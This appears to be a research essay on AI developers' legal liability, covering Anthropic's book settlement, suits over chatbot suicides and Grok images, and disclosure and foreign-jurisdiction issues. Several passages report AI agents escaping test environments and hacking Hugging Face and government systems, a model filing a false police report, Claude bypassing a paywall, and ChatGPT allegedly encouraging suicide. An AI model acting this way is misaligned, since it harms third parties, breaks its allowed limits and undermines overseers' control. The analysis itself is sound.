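Anthropic still faces lawsuits after the settlement, which covers only past copying of the listed books. Authors can still sue over what Claude writes or over anything Anthropic does later. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed a group of suits. Even at the maximum rate, damages for all 1,802 works would total only $270 million. Music publishers were already suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and in January 2026 they filed a second suit over more than 20,000 songs, which could cost Anthropic up to about $3 billion. Reddit has also sued over the use of its users' posts.

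None of this has visibly held the company back. The day before Alsup certified the class, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was seeking investment at a valuation that might exceed $100 billion. In early September, a week after the settlement became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. Investors were still willing to fund the company, though they may have expected a settlement all along. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that the payment was not big enough to threaten Anthropic's "viability or competitive position" (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case*).

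The payment was more than a tenth of the money Anthropic had just raised, but less than 0.1% of the company's value at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026.

One episode from the summer of 2025 fits the critics' view better. Days after the class certification, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich "dictators". Obsolete called the timing striking. A company that fears a huge damages award may well accept money it would otherwise refuse. But Amodei said the reason was that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and Anthropic had probably begun planning this before the certification.

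A smaller company might not have survived the same lawsuit. The statutory minimum doesn't depend on the defendant's size, so a start-up that had knowingly downloaded the same books would have owed at least $362 million. Saunders worries that only large technology companies and well-funded start-ups can afford settlements like Anthropic's, which would make it harder for new developers to compete.

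### Why a safety lawsuit would differ

Unlike the authors, someone injured by an AI system would have to prove a loss and its cause, and usually that the developer was at fault. A class action, which multiplies the damages, would also be harder to bring. Anthropic cited cases in which courts had refused to combine the claims of patients harmed by different doctors in different states, and Alsup replied that in the authors' case one company had done the same thing to every copyright owner. Families who blame a chatbot for a suicide are more like those patients, because each family would have to show how the chatbot affected the person who died. A class action would be more practical if a single flaw let an AI agent empty thousands of bank accounts.

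The precaution was also unusually simple, because Anthropic knew how to avoid pirating books and could estimate what that would cost. It can't guarantee that a model will never help someone make a weapon, so its switch to buying print copies is weak evidence that the fear of damages would prevent a catastrophe.

A developer that never tested its models for safety would have faced the same range of awards for the same piracy.

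## Which AI developers have been sued and what it has cost them

Critics claim that heavy liability falls mainly on careful developers. Lawsuits over injuries and security breaches are a better test of this claim than copyright cases. The table lists some of the most prominent American cases.

| Developer | Who sued, and over what | Remedy sought | Outcome | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, with Google | Families of minors who killed or harmed themselves (from 2024) | Damages and changes to the product | Settled in January 2026 | Undisclosed, partly insured |
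| Character.AI | Kentucky, over harm to minors (2026) | Penalties and an injunction | Kentucky has joined other states in the bankruptcy case | No known payment |
| OpenAI | Families and users, over suicides, a killing and mental breakdowns (from 2025) | Damages and changes to ChatGPT | No verdict by spring 2026 | Undisclosed legal fees |
| OpenAI | A legal nonprofit, over the Hugging Face break-in (2026) | An injunction and no money | OpenAI rejects the claim | Undisclosed legal fees |
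| Google | A father, over his son's suicide after using Gemini (2026) | Damages and changes to Gemini | No verdict by spring 2026 | Undisclosed legal fees |
| xAI | Women and teenagers, over fake sexual images (2026) | Damages and an injunction | No verdict by spring 2026 | Undisclosed legal fees |

No known payment in these cases comes near the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay for pirating books.

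### Deaths after conversations with ChatGPT

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. They said that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed on one day in November, four over suicides and three over mental breakdowns. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of the son who killed her. In January 2026 the mother of a Colorado man brought another suit over his suicide.

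These suits accuse OpenAI of carelessness. Several allege that it squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model involved, into one week to release it before Google's next model. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. It says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke the company's rules by getting around its safeguards. If the allegation about testing is true, OpenAI cut safety testing short to beat a competitor, though no American family had sued an AI developer over a death at that point.

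OpenAI took more precautions after the first suit. It acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and about five weeks later it introduced parental controls. Liability can't fully explain these changes, because the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children that September, and California was about to pass a law on companion chatbots. Parental controls also do little to delay the next model, so the threat of damages could plausibly lead a developer to add them even while it is racing its competitors.

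Losing all ten cases probably wouldn't endanger OpenAI. At $50 million each, the awards would total $500 million, and it would take 400 of them to reach the $20 billion in Trout's test. Two awards of that size would have exceeded all the cash Character.AI had when it filed for bankruptcy.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people, often by altering photos from the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

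The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in January over fake images of her. xAI sued her in return, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas. In March three plaintiffs from Tennessee filed a class action against xAI over images made from photographs of them as minors.

xAI's Grok is the clearest case in the table of a developer skipping an obvious safeguard. Google and OpenAI offered similar image generators to far more users but restricted sexual images more tightly, and the main lawsuits named xAI. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of caution better than most. However, Grok posted many of its pictures publicly on X, which made victims more likely to find them.

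xAI restricted the feature in mid-January, before most of the suits. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation, so xAI probably feared losing access to whole countries more than it feared damages.

### The suit over the Hugging Face break-in

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026, because its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. Liu reports that LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit".

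LASST is relying on California's computer crime law and on a newer state law that took effect on January 1, 2026. The newer law stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. It does not make developers strictly liable. The complaint alleges that OpenAI entered the systems "knowingly", and OpenAI can still reply that nobody there knew what the agents were doing. The federal hacking law is hard to apply to AI agents for much the same reason.

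A win for LASST would cost OpenAI little beyond legal fees unless its agents broke in somewhere again, in which case a judge could hold the company in contempt. The suit is therefore poor evidence about ruinous awards. It does fit one of the critics' complaints, because the break-in happened during a test of the agents' abilities, and a developer that never ran such tests would not have had this accident. But a careful developer would also make sure that its test environment could contain the agents.

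Hugging Face was one of several targets. Roll Call reports that AI companies have disclosed multiple incidents in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites.

### Where Character.AI's money went

Character.AI was much poorer than the other developers in the table, partly because of a deal it made before the first family sued. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and much of the money went to shareholders. That October the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself, filed the first of the suits over minors. Whatever its purpose, the deal had much the same effect as the dividends that van 't Veld and colleagues describe, because most of the money had left the company before the suits began.

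Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and in January 2026 the defendants settled her case and four others for undisclosed sums. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed the same month, also names the founders. The claimants did look for rich defendants, as critics of heavy liability predict, but the founders had run the company and Google had paid for its technology.

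Insurers reimbursed Character.ai for certain settlements, according to the company's court filings cited by Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*.

Running the chatbots was expensive even without lawsuits. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Koebler's reporting. In August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even though it saved money by adapting open-weight models instead of building its own.

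Critics also warn that a failing developer's staff will leave, and most of Character.AI's did. According to Rijo, 66 of its 86 full-time employees accepted jobs at Disney. Eighteen people remained on the payroll, six of them on the safety team. State attorneys general put the audience at more than 20 million people a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That is over 3 million for each remaining safety employee. The polluters that Ohlrogge studied returned to their earlier rate of violations after filing for bankruptcy. A chatbot company may find it harder to return to its earlier level of safety if the people who kept it safe have left.

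### What claimants stand to receive

Character.AI could not afford to keep operating, but it may be able to pay most of what it already owes. Rijo reports that it had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy. The two winning bids would add about $45 million in cash. The company expects the sales to close around December 31. If it kept losing money at the August rate until then, it would have a little over $80 million left before bankruptcy costs. Law360 put its debts at more than $50 million.

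People with new claims could still recover very little. If courts approved another $500 million in damages, and these claims ranked equally with $50 million of existing debts, each creditor would get about 15 cents on the dollar. People owed punitive damages could get even less, because in an American Chapter 7 liquidation those damages are paid only after ordinary debts, and that order often influences Chapter 11 cases too. The punitive damages that Weil proposes would therefore be worth least against developers that couldn't pay all their debts.

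Character.AI expects to shut down after the sale. Harrison Dupré reports that the chatbots' new owner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was incorporated on November 13, a day before Character.AI chose the buyer's $10 million offer as the opening bid for the app. The New York investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the new company.

Anyone the chatbots harm after the sale would therefore have to sue a company only weeks or months old, and courts rarely make investors pay a company's debts. Unless Octave gives that company substantial assets or insurance, the threat of damages may deter the new owner even less than it deterred the old one.

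### Lawsuits and safety grades

Testing whether lawsuits fall on careful developers requires a measure of how careful each developer is. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In the December 2025 index, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, with Anthropic slightly ahead, and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each received a D, and Alibaba a D−.

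The table of lawsuits includes two of the three companies with the best grades, but only one of the other five. This gives the critics only limited support, because three of those five are Chinese companies, which have fewer American users and are harder to sue in the United States. Among the five American companies, the table includes OpenAI, Google and xAI but not Anthropic or Meta, which have the highest and lowest scores of the five.

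Five companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the grades are a weak measure of caution. The panel relies largely on what companies publish or choose to tell it, so a developer can improve its grade by writing better documents. The index also considers current harms, so publicity about the ChatGPT deaths may have lowered OpenAI's grade. It did not cover Character.AI, and it came out before the Hugging Face break-in and most of the Grok images.

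The testing organization METR examined Anthropic's account of its own risks in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that misaligned Anthropic models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

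The company with the best score looked less careful once reviewers saw more than it had published. Its rivals might look worse under the same scrutiny, but a review of one company can't show whether they would.

### Audience and product

Large developers attract more lawsuits partly because they have more users. By the end of January 2026, OpenAI faced at least ten suits over deaths and breakdowns, and Character.AI had settled five suits. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, while Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users. That is roughly 1.25 suits per 100 million users for OpenAI and 25 for Character.AI.

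Some of that gap may reflect a lack of care, since Character.AI let minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots until November 2025. But the company also sold companionship to a young audience, while most people use ChatGPT for other things. Even a careful companionship app might attract more suits of this kind than a careless maker of accounting tools. Law firms also file related cases in batches, so the number of suits is only a rough guide to how often people get hurt.

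Anthropic's absence from the table is weak evidence of caution for the same reason. In 2025 the company earned most of its revenue from businesses. It required users of Claude to be adults, and Claude did not generate photographic images. Few of the people in the table could have suffered the same injury from Claude, however carelessly Anthropic had built it. Meta is also missing from the table, despite its D and a reported billion monthly users of its AI assistant.

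### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo allow a closer comparison, because they sold much the same self-driving taxi service and each had a parent company that could pay for accidents. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, and Alphabet owns most of Waymo.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and the company soon halted driverless trips across the country.

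Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to a California regulator. The total, about $10 million to $14 million, was at most about 0.14% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

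Damages therefore had little to do with Cruise's closure, unless GM feared much larger future claims. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more, because it couldn't carry passengers while Waymo expanded.

Waymo seems to have paid little for accidents. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo had an interest in the result, but insurance claims are harder to embellish than a safety report. If the figures are right, careful driving reduced what Waymo owed, as Weil would predict. But the saving can't explain much of Waymo's success. Even at $10 million each, the 24 claims it avoided would have cost $240 million, which is small compared with the billions investors have put into the company.

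California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road within weeks because the company needed a permit to run them. Character.AI needed no permit to offer its chatbots to children, and the chatbots have stayed online throughout the company's bankruptcy.

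## Whether safety promises and disclosures increase a developer's legal risk

California suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were. Critics of heavy liability worry about the opposite case, in which a developer's honest risk reports are used as evidence against it. How much this happens under American law depends on whether the developer published a warning, ran a test or made a promise.

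### Warnings, test results and promises as evidence

To prove negligence, victims have to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm. A developer that has published a report on how its model could help someone make a bioweapon can hardly deny that such harm was foreseeable. The report also makes negligence easier to prove against its rivals, because courts ask what a competent company in the industry should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and ruled that they had a duty to test their products.

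Test results are more dangerous to the company that has them, because punitive damages usually depend on what the defendant itself knew. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager severely burned in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at low speeds, and a fix would have cost a few dollars per car. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

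W. Kip Viscusi tested this effect on mock jurors in "Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?" (2000). The jurors tended to punish a carmaker more heavily if it had compared the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before rejecting it than if it had done no analysis. This is good evidence for the critics, but the carmaker left the danger in place in both cases, and a developer that finds and fixes a danger is in a much better position.

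Ignorance of a product's dangers doesn't always protect a company from punitive damages. In 1985 a California appeals court upheld such damages against a Johnson & Johnson company whose tampons had made a woman seriously ill, partly because the company hadn't tested the tampons enough despite complaints.

A broken promise can be unlawful in itself. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Investors can also sue. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders accused the company of exaggerating its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million.

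Courts usually dismiss claims over vague statements such as "we care about safety", so a specific promise, such as delaying a model until it passes a named test, carries the most legal risk. This gives developers a reason to stay vague. Anthropic's safety policy once contained a commitment that could have stopped a release. In February 2026 the company replaced it with published goals and grades its own progress on them, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He cited competition rather than lawsuits, but the change also removed the promise Anthropic could most easily have been accused of breaking.

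### How care can protect a developer

The same test reports and records of release decisions can help a developer in a negligence case, where they are its best evidence that it took reasonable care. If a developer clearly warned users about a specific danger, those users will struggle to win a claim that it failed to warn them. The warning doesn't help against a claim by a stranger who never saw it. A developer that has said in general terms that AI might kill everyone also hasn't warned parents about what a chatbot might say to their child.

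Some evidence rules are also meant to avoid discouraging repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, victims can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. California's rule is narrower, because the state's supreme court decided in 1974 that it doesn't apply to strict product liability. Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI in a California court for both negligence and strict product liability. A jury might therefore hear about the parental controls that OpenAI added after his death, but only for the strict liability claim. Neither rule covers tests that a company ran before the injury.

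Some states reward good practice with a legal defense. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard a defense against tort claims over data breaches. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defense if they discover a violation through their own adversarial testing. This defense applies only to penalties the state seeks under that law, so it wouldn't stop an injured person from suing.

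Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether openness brings more lawsuits. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims per patient visit fell by about a third after the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so openness may not explain the whole drop. But Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Viscusi found in 2019 that laws encouraging doctors to apologize had increased lawsuits against doctors who don't perform surgery. They argue that an apology can alert patients to a mistake they wouldn't otherwise have noticed. An AI developer could likewise prompt lawsuits by reporting a break-in by its agents that the victims hadn't noticed.

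### A suit built on the developers' own warnings

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing anything more capable than the best models they had on that date. They are not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs can't win under the unfair competition law they rely on.

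Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with incidents from 2026. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the groups allege that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. They also allege that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and that Claude bypassed a paywall to get vote-count data from Georgia.

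The groups then turn to what the companies have said:

- **OpenAI:** Sam Altman remarked in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world".
- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The company's prospectus warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.
- **SpaceX:** Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".
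- **Google:** A DeepMind paper described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".
- **Meta:** Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged concerns about keeping control of superintelligence.

Anthropic had filed the version of the prospectus that the groups quote only two days earlier.

That opening names only incidents involving OpenAI or Anthropic, but the groups seek the same order against all five companies. The other three gained nothing from having fewer known incidents. If each company had to stop at its own best model, the order would also preserve the leaders' advantage.

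The suit may well fail. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are skeptical of suing over AI risk before a disaster. The groups have to show that they lost money or property, which some nonprofits have done by pointing to staff time spent on a problem. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including the development of superintelligence, which no statute clearly bans. The quotations could do more damage in a later suit by people an AI system had injured, because they would help show that the company knew the risk.

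### A suit over support for slowing down

In another case, customers sued developers over their public support for caution. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that these statements completed an illegal agreement that would leave customers with worse products for their money.

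The subscribers object only to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, not to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules. But in the race models, a company that slows down alone may fall behind, so joint restraint is the form of care that matters most to people who blame the race.

Companies can break antitrust law only if they actually agree, and similar public statements may not prove an agreement. If the subscribers proved one, safety might be a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Friedman is more optimistic that courts would accept genuine safety agreements.

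The damages could be large because federal law triples them. If a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, their loss would be $1.2 billion and the award would be $3.6 billion. The subscribers could collect all of it from one company, which would have no right to make the other companies contribute.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety conversations. Altman answered that companies needn't wait for one, but holding those conversations without a waiver now looks legally riskier. Senator Hawley, who wants developers to pay for the damage their agents cause, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

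### Whether quieter companies fared better

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to Bot Mutiny, legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. If it does, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion.

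| Action in 2026 | Companies | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's suit (June) | OpenAI | Alleged harm to children and false claims about safety |
| Antitrust suit (September) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Public support for slowing down |
| Eight states' suits (October) | OpenAI | Users who allegedly received coaching in harming themselves or others |
| FTC demands for documents (October) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Safety incidents |
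| Nonprofits' suit (November) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Executives' warnings and safety incidents |
| European investigations (planned) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Agents that hacked outside systems |

The two official inquiries into safety incidents involve only Anthropic and OpenAI. This could be because regulators pursue companies that disclose more, as critics suggest, but it could also be because these two companies had more incidents. They also might not have been able to hide the incidents, since Hugging Face published its own findings and officials in Philadelphia spoke about the false report. A fair test would compare companies that had the same number of incidents but disclosed different amounts, which is difficult because outsiders can't count the incidents a company keeps quiet about.

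Saying little about safety doesn't protect a developer once the harm is visible. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation of X over sexualized images generated by Grok, whose developer, xAI, had received a D from a panel that graded AI companies on safety.

In September, Florida asked the judge in its suit to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports. The pause might have had more to do with the summer's break-ins than with Florida. If the motion did cause it, the threat of a court order led a developer to pause, which the race models suggest ordinary damages could not do.

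### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic claims in its prospectus that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). The claim carries some weight because Anthropic could owe investors damages if it were false. But the passage doesn't name a regulator or give an example.

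Companies going public also have a strong incentive to list every conceivable risk, because investors can sue over an important omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the section lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that have become better at concealing their objectives. These warnings protect Anthropic against shareholders, who could hardly claim after a disaster that the company had hidden the danger, but they also give injured third parties useful evidence.

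In the filing, Anthropic also warns of government enforcement that similar rivals might not face, and lists an FTC inquiry and its dispute with the Pentagon, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a security risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. A federal court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company's speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. The dispute shows that a company can suffer for setting limits on its product, but it did not involve disclosing test results or paying damages.

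In its filing, Anthropic tells investors that the rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry slows down too. By his account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold any shares to the public, enough to pay for the $100 billion accident in the two-firm example. But it had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, so paying for the accident might still have left it short of money.

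### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things that directors of such companies must balance under Delaware law: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

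Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who put safety ahead of profit. Ordinary directors already have wide discretion over spending, so the status matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the public.

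People harmed by the company can't enforce this duty. Under Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because the company's conduct affects them. Section 367 allows only shareholders to sue over the balancing, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first-day value, 2% would have been $35 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. If shareholders do sue, a court will accept an informed decision by directors with no personal stake unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

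None of this limits what the company owes in tort. If a Claude agent emptied someone's bank account, that person could sue Anthropic for negligence as if it were an ordinary corporation, and a huge award would be just as ruinous. The statute doesn't give victims a stronger claim either, though their lawyers would probably remind a jury of the company's stated purpose.

Anthropic also has a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company and are meant to guard its mission. The trust picks three of the seven directors on its own and nominates a fourth, whose appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Gadinis doubts that the trust could remove a majority of the board. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

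Directors of any Delaware company can face a suit for failing to watch for danger. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety before an outbreak killed three people. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. A board that makes a genuine effort to monitor safety usually meets this duty, but complete ignorance is legally risky for directors.

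### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Shavell's "Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk" (1992) examines how liability affects a company's incentive to study its own risks. Strict liability gives the company good reason to do so. Under negligence, the incentive depends on whether courts consider only what the company knew or also what it should have found out.

Wendy Wagner argued in "Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products" (1997) that a company that does no research on its products may escape even strict liability. Victims must prove that the product caused their illness, and often only the manufacturer could have done the research to show it.

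Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would do $2 billion of harm. A test that always finds the flaw costs $20 million, and fixing it costs $100 million. On average, testing and fixing cost $30 million and prevent $200 million of harm.

| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, victims can always prove the cause | $200 million | $30 million | Yes |
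| Strict liability, victims can prove it one time in ten without test results | $20 million | $30 million | No |
| Negligence, based on what the developer knew | $0 | $30 million | No |
| Negligence, based on what it should have known | $200 million | $30 million | Yes |

Wagner proposed that courts presume causation when a manufacturer has skipped basic safety tests. In the second row, that would raise the cost of not testing to $200 million and make the test worthwhile. Proving causation should be easier for AI agents that leave logs of what they did than for a chemical that causes cancer decades later. It could be difficult for bioweapons, because investigators might never learn which model helped the attacker.

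### California's disclosure law

Another remedy is to make every developer disclose, so that keeping quiet is no longer an advantage. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. They must summarize their risk assessments when they release such a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Anthropic endorsed the law, which Lansing considers far weaker than the vetoed SB 1047.

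Under SB 53, a developer that breaks a safety promise also violates the law, whether or not anyone relied on the promise. This makes an ambitious plan riskier than a modest one, because the law lets developers choose most of their own tests and thresholds. Requiring all developers to disclose removes the advantage of staying silent, but a developer can still benefit from choosing easy tests, as it could have under the Illinois shield bill.

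The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. In the second row of the table, skipping the test saves the developer $10 million, so one fine wouldn't change its decision. Complying doesn't protect a developer from damages, and victims' lawyers can use what it publishes. The law also wouldn't have covered Character.AI, because its revenue never came near the threshold and its chatbots harmed teenagers one at a time rather than in a catastrophe.

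## Whether damages can reach foreign developers and open-weight models

California can fine a developer that has an office and customers in the state, but one in Shanghai may have no American office or bank account. Critics of heavy liability conclude that making domestic developers pay damages gives the market to foreign ones. In the two-firm example, strict liability does widen a careless rival's lead if the courts can't reach that rival.

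Few real companies are completely out of reach, though. The threat of damages depends on what a developer would lose by refusing to pay, not on its total wealth. Suppose a foreign developer owns $100 billion, but an American court could reach only $5 billion of it, including the value of future sales to Americans. After the $100 billion accident, the developer could refuse to pay, leave the American market and lose $5 billion. Its expected damages would be $150 million, the same as for a firm that owned only $5 billion, instead of $3 billion.

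### From a lawsuit to a payment

To collect from a foreign developer, a claimant has to establish jurisdiction, deliver the court papers, win a judgment and find something to seize.

An American court usually has jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant, only if the company deliberately did business in the state and the claim arises from that business. For federal claims such as copyright, ties to the United States as a whole can be enough when no single state's courts have jurisdiction. Most injury claims arise under state law, so a family suing over a chatbot would have to show the company's ties to a particular state. Selling subscriptions there would probably be enough, but posting a free model that someone there downloaded might not be.

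Delivering the lawsuit papers to a foreign developer, which lawyers call service, can take more than a year. China requires foreign claimants to serve papers through a government office and doesn't accept service by mail. If the company ignores the case, the judge can rule against it by default, but a default judgment is often worth little unless the company has American bank accounts or is owed money by American app stores.

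A claimant with a 70% chance of success at each of the four stages would collect only 24% of the time. Awards four times as large could offset those odds if the developer had enough money that the claimant could collect. But if the larger awards applied to every developer, American developers would also owe four times as much.

American homeowners went through all four stages with Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese company whose drywall gave off corrosive gas. They sued in 2009, and Taishan ignored them until a judge awarded seven Virginia families $2.6 million by default. It then disputed jurisdiction for years, lost, and stopped appearing in court. In 2014 the judge barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Taishan paid the seven families the next year, and in 2019, ten years after the homeowners sued, it agreed to a $248 million settlement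 of most remaining claims. The threat to its American business seems to have made it pay.

### The studios' suit against MiniMax

The best current test of whether damages can reach a foreign AI developer is a copyright suit against MiniMax, a Shanghai company that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued in a California federal court in September 2025 over Hailuo, MiniMax's app for generating images and short videos from written prompts. They say that MiniMax trained Hailuo on their films and that it produces near-perfect copies of characters such as Darth Vader.

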